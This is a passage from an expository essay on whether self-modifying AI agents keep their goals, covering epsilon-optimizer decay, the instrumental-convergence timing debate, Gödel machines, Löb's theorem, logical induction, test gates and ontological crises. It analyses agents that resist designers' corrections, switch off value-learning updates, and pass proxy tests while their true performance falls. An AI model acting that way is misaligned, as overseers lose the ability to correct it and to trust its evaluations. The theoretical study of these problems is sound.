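Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent's choices are only nearly the best. It defines an ε-optimizer as an agent whose expected discounted utility is within a small amount ε of the maximum.

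An agent like this can install a successor that will go badly wrong later, because discounting makes the later damage look small. Suppose the chess agent tolerates an error of 0.01 and considers a successor that will play properly for 59 games and then lose every game. Losing every game from now on would reduce its utility by 5, but from 59 games away the loss counts for only 5 × 0.9⁵⁹, which is just under 0.01. A perfect optimizer would reject the successor because 4.99 is less than 5, but the ε-optimizer may accept it because the difference is within its tolerance.

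Tětek and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general limit. If the agent at step *t* stands to lose an amount δ of its future utility, that loss was worth γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step. The first agent could tolerate at most ε, so

δ ≤ ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − γ). The limit grows exponentially with time, and they show that an agent can come close to reaching it. It is also an average over what the agent might observe. In a sufficiently unlikely situation, a successor could fail completely right away.

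A more patient agent takes longer to decay. With γ = 0.99 and the same error relative to the maximum, the chess agent could lose everything after about 620 games instead of 60. An ε-optimizer that can't modify itself stays within ε of the best throughout.

An agent may instead optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs. Suppose its utility function differs from what its designers want by up to 0.01 at every step. It could then misjudge the value of any plan by up to 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If it overrates one plan by that much and underrates another by the same amount, it can lose 0.2 by choosing the wrong one. If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 instead, it can lose up to about 1.65. Both losses start out larger than the ε-optimizer's 0.01, but neither grows, because the agent keeps choosing the successors that are best according to its slightly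 mistaken goal or beliefs, so the original error stays the same size.

This counts against the claim that intelligence keeps goals fixed, because no real agent optimizes perfectly. Tětek and colleagues doubt that remembering it makes mistakes would necessarily protect an agent, since it could make the same kind of mistake while thinking about its mistakes.

This is a worst case, however, not a prediction that every imperfect agent will decay this way. The model also allows unlimited self-modification and includes nobody who could correct the agent. The decay matters only to someone who gives the distant future more weight than the agent does. That probably includes the designers, who may have made the agent discount the future only to keep the calculations manageable.

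### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

Omohundro and Bostrom rely on instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that this kind of rationality never requires an agent to keep its goal, because it only governs how an agent pursues the ends it has.

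They ask exactly when an agent that abandons its goal is supposed to have gone wrong. While it has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it. After it gives the goal up, it may fail to do what the goal required, but this is no longer a failure by its own standards. So it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

One critic replied with a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose interest overnight and leave the wall unfinished unless she presses a "goal preserve" button before the first day ends. The critic argued that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and needs to press it to get one. The critic agreed that she does nothing irrational on the second day, when she no longer cares about the wall.

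Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply and call it the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure now that you will later lack a means you need, as a painter does by throwing away tomorrow's paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because losing the goal never causes an agent to fail at something it still wants. The critic answered that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means to a goal, rather than in failing to achieve it, and that Marian doesn't take those means while she still has the goal.

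The argument continued in an online discussion of another example from *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. One participant said she had failed at the goal she had on Monday. Southan replied that she had not failed at a goal of her own, since she no longer has that goal on Tuesday. By that count, she never fails, whether she keeps the goal or abandons it.

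Southan's count depends on looking only at failures. If Ronya keeps her goal, she eats the cake and succeeds once, but if she abandons it, she never succeeds. An agent that only wants to avoid failing may have no reason to keep its goal, but one that wants to bring something about usually does.

The dispute comes down to whether the agent judges the future by the goal it has now or the goals it will have later. Another participant wrote these as two different quantities for an agent to maximize:

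E[ Σ V_t0(s_t) ] or E[ Σ V_t(s_t) ]

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*. The first formula applies the agent's present values, *V*ₜ₀, to every future state, so an agent using it will normally protect those values. The second applies whatever values the agent has at each time, so an agent using it would want to give itself very easy goals immediately, as the hedonistic chess agent does.

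Southan rejected the comparison with hedonistic agents. Southan claimed only that an agent that gives up its goal breaks no rule of instrumental rationality, not that agents will change their goals, and accepted that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it. Southan suggested that an agent could even consider the future with its present goal in mind, yet regard as irrelevant any failure that occurs when it no longer has that goal.

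Several participants thought that Southan and colleagues were describing an extremely short-sighted agent. Suppose a paperclip machine has two options that each produce ten clips today, but one will also make it want to bake cakes tomorrow. The machine has no reason to prefer either option if it cares only about today's clips, but it will avoid the change if it counts tomorrow's clips too. Southan answered that short-sightedness has nothing to do with the argument.

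Even an agent that looks ahead may give up part of its goal. One participant imagined a machine whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. If it is sure that killing people could never produce more clips, it can drop the ban on killing without expecting its behaviour to change. The edit would be dangerous if the machine had overlooked something.

Gandhi is an imperfect example for settling the question. He may refuse the pill because he believes murder is morally wrong, a reason that an AI built to destroy buildings might not have. He may also have well-being that a change of goals could damage. Southan argues that the instrumental convergence thesis can't rely on moral beliefs or well-being, because it is supposed to apply to any superintelligence, including one that has neither.

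Southan and colleagues are right that having a goal, in their thin sense of intending to bring something about, doesn't by itself commit an agent to keeping it. But the delay objection holds for an agent that chooses its actions by how well they serve its present goal over the whole future, because such an agent would treat keeping the goal as one of the means to achieving it. Whether real AI systems will be like this is an empirical question. One participant thought it likely, because people are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that isn't. Southan found that plausible but called the argument narrower than Omohundro's or Bostrom's, since it depends on what kind of AI people build.

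### An agent with random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests Bostrom's thesis without assuming anything about what the agent wants. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, picks her desires at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices would then be rational for her. Sia is biased towards one of her *n* options if the chance that she chooses it is greater than 1/*n*.

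Sia has a bias towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom predicted. She also tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance and choices that give her more options later. Gallow finds no such bias towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list: survival, self-improvement, new technology and gathering resources.

With two options, a 51% chance of choosing one of them would count as a bias in this sense. Gallow also describes a case where Sia has no reason to preserve her desires. She has two buttons and wants only to push the left one as often as possible, but pushing either button makes her want only to push the other.

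Gallow also warns against assuming that an agent will pursue everything that would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most people don't try to become one because it would take too much effort. The same applies to guarding a goal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an accident will change the chess agent's utility function to "always 1". By its present standards, the change would be a loss of 4.5, so the expected loss is 0.045. If a safeguard would reduce its utility by more than that, a perfectly rational agent will leave its goal unprotected.

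### The cost of keeping a goal

An agent that protects its goal will also protect it from the people who built it. Suppose the chess agent's designers realize that they should have built a teacher, which would let beginners win most of the time and so win only 20% of its games. Under the agent's present utility function, the correction is worth 2 and staying the same is worth 5, so the agent will resist the change and would give up as much as 3 to prevent it. The designers may be entirely right about what the agent should do, but that affects the agent's decision only if its present goal gives it weight.

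Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as a drawback of their realistic agents, which Theorem 16 shows to be safe from harmful self-modification. An agent that would accept correction without trying to cause or prevent it might avoid the problem. But a participant in the discussion of the timing problem believed that nobody had yet found a satisfactory mathematical description of such an agent.

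A realistic agent may also stop exploring. Designers often make a learning agent try a random action now and then, in case its model of the world is wrong. The agent estimates that most of these experiments lower its expected utility, so it may remove the code that causes them. It would then be worse at discovering new threats and noticing that its old defences no longer work.

Learning what to value can fail in the same way. Designers who can't write down exactly what they want might give an agent a provisional utility function and update it as people rate the agent's behaviour. A realistic agent would judge each future update by its current utility function. It would expect the updates to make its successors worse at pursuing that function, so it would want to switch the updates off.

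The designers could instead give the agent a single fixed goal, such as doing what its users want, and let it treat the users' ratings as evidence of what they want. Learning would then change the agent's beliefs about how to achieve the goal, and the agent would have a reason to keep learning. But if the designers chose the wrong users or defined "want" badly, the agent would resist the designers' attempts to correct that too.

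## A machine that must prove its successor keeps the goal

The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model knows what each rewrite of its code will do, but a real agent has to find out. It has to check that its successor contains the same goal, which it can often do by comparing the two programs bit by bit. It also has to check that the successor's behavior will serve that goal. A paperclip machine could copy "make paperclips" perfectly into a successor whose planning code has a bug that sends all its wire to the scrapyard.

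### The Gödel machine

The most demanding way to check a successor is to prove a theorem about it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it proves that the rewrite is useful. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

The machine starts with two programs. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher runs beside it and looks for better code. The searcher works from axioms, which are statements taken as true without proof. These describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about its surroundings, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and its utility function. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print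 its own code.

The searcher keeps producing pairs, each made up of a proposed rewrite and an attempted proof. The machine runs the rewrite only if the proof ends in a statement of this form:

u(run the rewrite at time t) > u(keep the present code, and keep searching, at time t)

Here *u* is the current utility function, usually the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life. The statement includes a time because a rewrite may no longer be worth making once the machine has found and checked a proof.

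The machine can compare the two sides without calculating either exactly. If new code does the same job twice as fast and takes a moment to install, the machine can prove that the code is better without knowing how many paperclips it will ever make. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that setting off now beats staying at home, so it rewrites that part of its plan and leaves the rest for later.

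A Gödel machine can even replace its utility function, provided it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. The proof concerns results, so the goal doesn't have to remain in the code. Schmidhuber points out that in some dull environments the best policy is to repeat one action as fast as possible, and the machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A paperclip machine in such an environment might keep only a loop that bends wire, which would still serve its goal as well as anything could.

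### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that running it now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This is because keeping the present code includes continuing to search, so its value, the right-hand side of the inequality, already accounts for every rewrite the machine might find later.

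Suppose the paperclip machine would make 700 clips if its present code never changed. The searcher finds a rewrite that would make 800 but would delete the searcher. If the machine keeps its present code, the searcher would find another rewrite tomorrow that brings the total to 880. The machine therefore waits, even though the first rewrite would make more clips than the present code would if it never changed.

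The theorem compares a rewrite only with what the present searcher would go on to find, so it excludes even a very good rewrite that the searcher could never prove useful. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, since contradictory axioms can prove anything, including that the machine should scrap the wire. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. If they state that thieves never come through the roof, the machine may prove that it should sell the roof alarm. Schmidhuber suggests a version in which proofs establish only that a statement is true with some probability, partly because real hardware makes mistakes.

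Finding the proofs can be very slow. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each program a share of its time that shrinks as the program gets longer. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one step in every 10²⁰. At a billion steps a second, that is one step every 3,000 years. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in the sense that the slowdown is a constant factor that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof. The hope is that the machine will find an easy improvement to its own searcher early on.

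People often asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from being destructive. He answered that the machine makes its first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, taking into account all the later changes it leads to. That first proof is difficult because the machine must show that proofs nobody has found yet will lead to good results, if its successor will also choose rewrites by proof.

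### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) tries to describe agents that could prove their successors will keep their goals. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, which approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that if all these agents share the same axioms, trusting a later agent means being able to prove that whatever it concludes will be true.

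The most direct way of building such an agent runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write *T* ⊢ *P* for "*T* proves *P*". Write □*P* for the same claim expressed as a statement inside *T*. This is possible because a proof is a string of symbols, and arithmetic can represent strings as numbers. Löb's theorem is

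If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

In words, if a system can prove that *P* would be true if the system proved it, then the system can already prove *P*.

A consistent system *T* of this kind cannot prove in advance that all its proofs are right, because it cannot prove □*P* → *P* for every *P*. For example, let *P* be "0 = 1". If *T* could prove "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem *T* would prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

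The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *S* that amounts to "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Then *T* can reason as follows:

1. If *T* proves *S*, then *T* also proves that it proves *S*, because it can check the proof.
2. *S* and □*S* together imply *P*. So if *T* proves *S*, it also proves *P*. In symbols, □*S* → □*P*.
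3. By assumption □*P* → *P*, so □*S* → *P*.
4. That is exactly what *S* asserts, so *T* has now proved *S*.
5. Since *T* has proved *S*, it can prove □*S*, and step 3 then gives *P*.

### Why an agent can't vouch for a copy of itself

Suppose a paperclip machine wants to build a successor to guard its wire. Both machines follow the same rule: take an action only if *T* proves that the wire will be safe if they take it. The successor will be cleverer, so the parent can't predict which action it will choose. For each possible action *b*, let *P* be the statement "if the successor does *b*, the wire will be safe". The parent reasons:

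1. The successor will do *b* only if *T* proves *P*.
2. So if the successor does *b*, then □*P*.
3. If □*P* → *P*, then *P* is true and the wire will be safe.

The parent can prove the first two steps by reading the successor's code. To finish the argument, it needs □*P* → *P* for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only where it can already prove *P*. The Löbian obstacle is that the parent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action open to the successor is safe, which means doing the successor's reasoning for it.

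The parent may know that the successor has the same goal and follows the same rule, and still be unable to prove that its behaviour will be safe. The wire will still be fine if everything *T* proves is true. The parent can also check a proof that the successor has already written by going through it line by line. It has difficulty only with trusting proofs before anyone has found them.

The parent could avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger system. Let *T*₀ be the basic system, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom "if *T*₀ proves *P*, then *P*" for every statement *P*. These axioms say that *T*₀ is sound, not that *T*₁ is, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. A parent that uses *T*₁ can therefore trust a successor that uses *T*₀. But if that successor is to trust a successor of its own, the new one must use a system weaker than *T*₀.

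Designers can delay this problem by starting higher in the sequence, with *T*₂ justifying trust in *T*₁, *T*₃ in *T*₂, and so on. Ellery's fleet of probes, which stops after 24 generations, could start with *T*₂₄ and finish with *T*₀. An agent that keeps modifying itself without a fixed limit would eventually run out of levels, whatever level it started at. The goal stays the same in every copy, but the agents become less able to pursue it, because each successor can prove less than its parent and may have to pass up a safe and useful action that its parent would have approved.

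### Trust without the descent

A method called parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same proof system. In a simple version, the system uses an unspecified whole number κ and has an extra kind of axiom: if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. When κ is 0, the axiom is true because its condition isn't met. If everything the system proves is true when κ is 5, then the axiom is also true when κ is 6, because it applies the proved statements only to 5. The same reasoning works for every later number.

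Suppose each machine acts only if it can prove that the wire will be safe for the next κ days. The successor takes over tomorrow and will act only if it proves that the wire will be safe for κ days from then. The parent can conclude from this that the wire will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If the parent can also show that the wire is safe today, it has the κ days its own rule requires. The successor can use the same argument about the machine it builds, so no machine has to be weaker than the one that built it.

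However, no machine in the line can prove how large κ is, or even that it is greater than 0, so the argument never gives a machine an outright proof that the wire will be safe tomorrow. The argument also works better for goals like "No wire is stolen", which can only fail on a particular day. If the goal is to build a wire mill sooner or later, each machine could leave the work to the next without breaking any promise about the coming κ days.

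Another way to avoid the problem is to have the machine reason with probabilities instead of certainties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason this way. Such an agent only has to think that its successor's conclusions are likely to be true, without asserting that they all are. But ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it doesn't help an agent that is unsure what its own program will compute.

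*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The paper treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. If the algorithm kept pricing such shares at 30 cents, a trader could make money for ever by selling them. A reasoner is called a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices.

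Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs. Roughly,

P_now(X | P_later(X) ≥ 0.95) ≳ 0.95

If the inductor learned that its later self would give *X* a probability of at least 95%, it would now give *X* a probability of at least about 95%. The sign ≳ allows for an error that shrinks towards zero the longer the inductor runs.

The inductor can't have this trust if it knows its future beliefs exactly. Let *X* be the sentence "my later self will give this sentence less than 95%". If the inductor learns that its later self will give *X* at least 95%, it knows that *X* is false and should give it a probability of zero. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, the theorem avoids this by letting the present self know the later self's beliefs only to limited precision. The later self can then settle on a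 probability so close to 95% that the present self can't tell whether it is below 95%.

A logical inductor comes to trust arithmetic in much the same way. Given a series of methods for finding a contradiction, it learns to predict that each will fail, however long the method runs. It avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because it never becomes certain that arithmetic contains no contradiction.

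The guarantees hold in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how long that is. They call the algorithm impractical and note that it doesn't make decisions. Its self-trust also covers only the beliefs that the same algorithm will reach after more computation. A paperclip machine has to establish what a redesigned successor will do with its wire, and a successor with accurate beliefs about wire could still have a different goal, such as making staples.

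### Agents with no wish to change themselves

Demski and colleagues turned from beliefs to decisions. In their terms, an earlier version of an agent trusts a later version if it wouldn't prefer to modify the later version, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions trust later ones to keep those properties.

Many agents that maximize expected utility fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor of the agent's behavior tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that considers only its current situation will refuse. Before the toss, that agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into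 one that pays.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. An updateless agent pays the $10 without needing to rewrite itself first. The ordinary paperclip machine had to start valuing revenge for its own sake before a thief would believe its threat. If thieves can predict what an updateless machine will do, it could deter them while still caring only about paperclips. It may hunt them down at a loss because this was the best policy to have adopted in advance.

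Demski and colleagues proved that an updateless agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, and the two are worth the same if rewards depend only on behaviour. The result is of limited use because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation, leaving its later versions nothing to work out.

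Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wanted an agent to be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do, as anyone must when building something cleverer than themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) presented a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this problem, which they called Vingean reflection.

Demski and colleagues therefore also considered an updateless agent that chooses one action at a time. Its expectations about its own choices can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is the better choice. It may then end up with $5 instead of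 $10, which would give it a good reason to rewrite itself.

Their most realistic theorem rules out such traps by assumption. The agent need not know its own future actions, but each self-modification must change its response to only one situation. The agent must also judge how well its later choice will turn out as accurately as if it knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Like Hibbard's proof, the theorem still allows modifications to which the agent is indifferent.

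Combining this approach with logical induction would give a more believable agent, but the two aren't yet compatible. An updateless agent relies on the beliefs it started with, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might help, and admit that the theorem they hope to prove would still be "woefully unrealistic". They also expect some limits on self-modification to remain, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

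### Whether an agent needs a proof

Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on controlling AI, argues that such a proof may be unnecessary. People have no axiom that guarantees their own reasoning, and they trust it as far as they do because experience has shown it to be fairly reliable. An AI that shares its designers' values and judges evidence as well as they do could assess a successor in the same way, by estimating how good it would be for that successor to exist. If a change were too risky, a sensible AI would recognize this and not make it.

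Christiano also doubts that an AI would have to get a huge number of changes right. Ten upgrades that each add 30% to its efficiency would make it more than 13 times as efficient, and by then it could redo the earlier work much better. If each upgrade had a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the risk from all ten would be about 1%. Christiano thinks related changes tend to fail together, so it is misleading to treat a million of them as independent risks, which at the same odds would make failure almost certain.

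The forum post *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* is more pessimistic. It argues that where strong goal-seeking acts on every part of a system, nothing lasts unless something actively preserves it, so the older work on tiling is still relevant. Christiano would rely on ordinary engineering to preserve the goal. Earlier versions can monitor later ones at work, and bugs that subtly change a program's goal while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended should be much rarer than bugs in general.

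That is plausible for accidental bugs in an AI that starts out with the right values. But the argument assumes that the AI can already estimate how good a successor would be, and that its tests would detect a successor that had changed for the worse.

### What a test can establish

Current AI agents that rewrite their own code mostly rely on tests. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied the limits of any automatic gate that accepts or rejects a proposed update. The gate could be a set of tests, a second AI that reviews code, or a proof checker, as long as it always reaches a decision. They call a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

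Their first theorem shows that no gate can be both if it has to handle every possible program. In the proof, a program's true score is 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The present program scores 0. Someone then proposes an update that contains the gate's own code and uses it to find out what the gate will decide about the update itself:

- If the gate accepts the update, the update outputs 0. It is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound.
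- If the gate rejects the update, the update outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

A second theorem shows that no gate can do even the easier job of picking one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. The list can include a program that fails if the gate picks it and succeeds if the gate doesn't. A gate that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time can't exist either, because an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of tosses and give the majority answer. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write a program that defeats the gate, but such a program still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person.

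Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate is sound if it rejects every update and complete if it accepts every update. The Gödel machine is more useful than a gate that rejects everything, and it is sound as long as its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show that any sound gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. To prove that an update is better, the gate has to prove that the present program will never output 1, but some programs run forever and cannot be proved to do so. An agent that requires proof therefore protects its goal partly by rejecting good methods.

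These worst-case results depend on programs that can run for any length of time. If the gate gives each program a fixed time limit and considers a fixed number of proposals, it can run them all and pick one that scores higher than the present program. An update that contains the whole gate is no longer a threat, because running the gate takes longer than the limit allows, so the update times out and scores 0. The gate is then sound and complete, but only for the score within the time limit. That score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal.

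Moser and colleagues then show that a long run of correct decisions about the proxy can ruin the real score. Suppose a paperclip machine has to inspect four places for signs of thieves. The gate counts the places the machine inspects correctly within ten seconds. The original program gets all four right but takes eleven seconds on each.

| Program | Door | Window | Roof | Drain | Correct within 10 seconds | Correct in the end |
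|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | Fast | Slow | Slow | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| After two updates | Fast | Fast | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

Each update makes one inspection fast and another one wrong. The gate already counts slow inspections as failures, so the timed score doesn't drop when one of them becomes wrong, and the gate accepts both updates. With 100 places and 50 updates of this kind, the timed score would rise from 0 to 50 while the true score fell from 100 to 50. This can happen without anyone trying to fool the gate or any program referring to itself.

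Moser and colleagues constructed this sequence to show that harm is possible, and a real series of updates might do none. But the gate gives no reason to expect a harmless series. An update that sped up the door inspection and left the other three unchanged would also have a timed score of 1, so the gate would not favor it over a harmful one.

All three programs could contain the same written goal, such as an instruction to inspect every place correctly. Error-correcting code might keep that instruction intact in memory while the machine's behaviour fulfilled it less and less well.

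A longer time limit would expose the problem. At twelve seconds, the three programs score 4, 3 and 2, and the gate rejects the first update. Moser and colleagues recommend using a short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. If whatever proposes the updates can learn when the longer tests happen and how long they last, it may be able to adapt to them too. It is an open question how fast the true score could then fall.

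A fixed limit is also harder to set for a test that involves the outside world. Moser and colleagues show how to calculate an agent's exact expected score if it has finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a cap on its computing time at each step, and surroundings whose probabilities and rewards the gate can compute. But the gate has no table of probabilities for what thieves will do. If it can only estimate the scores, its estimates may not show which of two close scores is higher. The gate can still be sound if it accepts an update only when its estimates guarantee a clear margin, but it will then reject small improvements.

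Requiring proof would not have kept the inspections in place if the machine's utility function had been the timed score. A Gödel machine with that utility function could adopt the same two updates after proving that each one served its goal. The goal would stay the same and the machine would pursue it better after each update, but thieves would still come in through the roof and the drain.

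## An agent whose concepts change as it learns

A machine that checks whether its successor will look after its wire needs a way to tell what counts as wire. Proofs and tests usually assume it has one, but an agent that learns may change its concept of wire along with its other concepts.

### A file of values

The simplest way to protect a goal from learning is to keep it in a separate file. The learning process can change the agent's beliefs, skills and plans, but it can only read the file. *AGI and Lock-in* gives an explicit utility function as an example of this. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested that values would then stay fixed by default, and one of the paper's writers largely agreed. If an agent could learn and improve itself without any risk to the file, designers could preserve its goals just by storing enough copies with error correction, and most worries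 about drift inside the agent would disappear.

The file could contain a goal about the agent's own inputs, which is easy to write down. AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, maximizes the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, and it can keep reading those numbers whatever it learns about the world. But the makers of a paperclip machine want paperclips, and an agent whose goal concerns only its readings has the same reason to tamper with them as the chess agent did. A goal about the outside world has to be written in terms of the agent's model, so the designers must make assumptions about what the agent will learn, as Hibbard acknowledged.

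A new threat can make those assumptions false. Suppose the paperclip machine's model contains only whole objects, such as wire, doors, thieves and paperclips, and its file gives a value of 1 to each object of the type "paperclip". Then its steel wire starts to crumble, even though the doors are locked. To stop the damage, the machine has to learn that steel contains iron atoms, which combine with oxygen in damp air. Its new model predicts rust well but consists entirely of atoms. Nothing in the model has the type "paperclip", so the file now gives every possible future a value of zero, even though the file itself hasn't changed.

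An agent's ontology is its account of what things exist and how they behave. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the term "ontological crisis" for the situation where an agent replaces its ontology and can no longer apply its old goal.

Designers could try to prevent a crisis by forbidding the agent to replace the concepts in its goal. The essay *Ontology identification* explains how this might go wrong for an agent that wants diamonds, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its designers don't know that atoms have parts, so they allow it to consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. When the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating them. It will then try to increase the number of diamonds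 in the imaginary world outside that computer, and nobody knows what it would do in our world.

A more realistic agent would keep several levels of description at once, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. The paperclip machine could keep "paperclip" on its upper level and study rust on a lower one. It would still need a rule for deciding which arrangements of atoms are paperclips, and *Ontology identification* treats writing such rules for changing models as an open problem. According to the essay, the problem is likely to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, since an agent may reorganize its concepts just to compute with them more efficiently.

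### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc worked out one way to translate a goal. In these models, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, which the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. For each action, a table *T* gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent may replace its model, but its possible actions and observations stay the same.

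The old utility function assigns a number to each old state. De Blanc leaves it alone and builds a translator, φ, from new states to old ones. Because a new state may not match any single old state, φ gives a probability for each possible match. The value of a new state is the average value of its matches:

U_new(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U_old(old state)

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second translator, here called ψ, that goes from old states to new ones. The aim is for each model to be able to stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations:

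ψ T_old φ ≈ T_new and φ T_new ψ ≈ T_old

A_old φ ≈ A_new and A_new ψ ≈ A_old

De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability in the model and *q* is the probability obtained by translation. The divergence is zero if *p* and *q* always agree, and large if the translation gives a low probability to something likely in the model. A program starts with random translators and repeatedly makes small adjustments that reduce the total divergence.

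De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, but it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. The table below shows the matches given by the best translator from ten runs of the program. The last column adds a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left, to show what happens when a goal involves a cell with no clear match.

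| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. An agent with the other goal would now be half satisfied with the middle cell, which didn't exist in its old model.

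Even the best translator does not reproduce the new model's predictions exactly. In the five-cell model, a step to the right from the middle cell always leads to the fourth cell. If the agent makes the same prediction through the old model, it gives the fourth cell a probability of only 36%, the fifth 50% and the middle cell 14%. This one mismatch adds log(1/0.36), or about 1.02, to the total.

The method leaves a choice open because goals that coincided in the old corridor differ in the new one. With four cells, the right end is also three steps from the left end. With five cells, an agent that wants to be three steps from the left end should stop one cell short of the right end. De Blanc mentions this answer and considers it a bit of a stretch. The method rules it out because the fourth cell doesn't look like an end to the agent, but that may have nothing to do with why anyone wanted the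 agent to stand at the right end of the old corridor.

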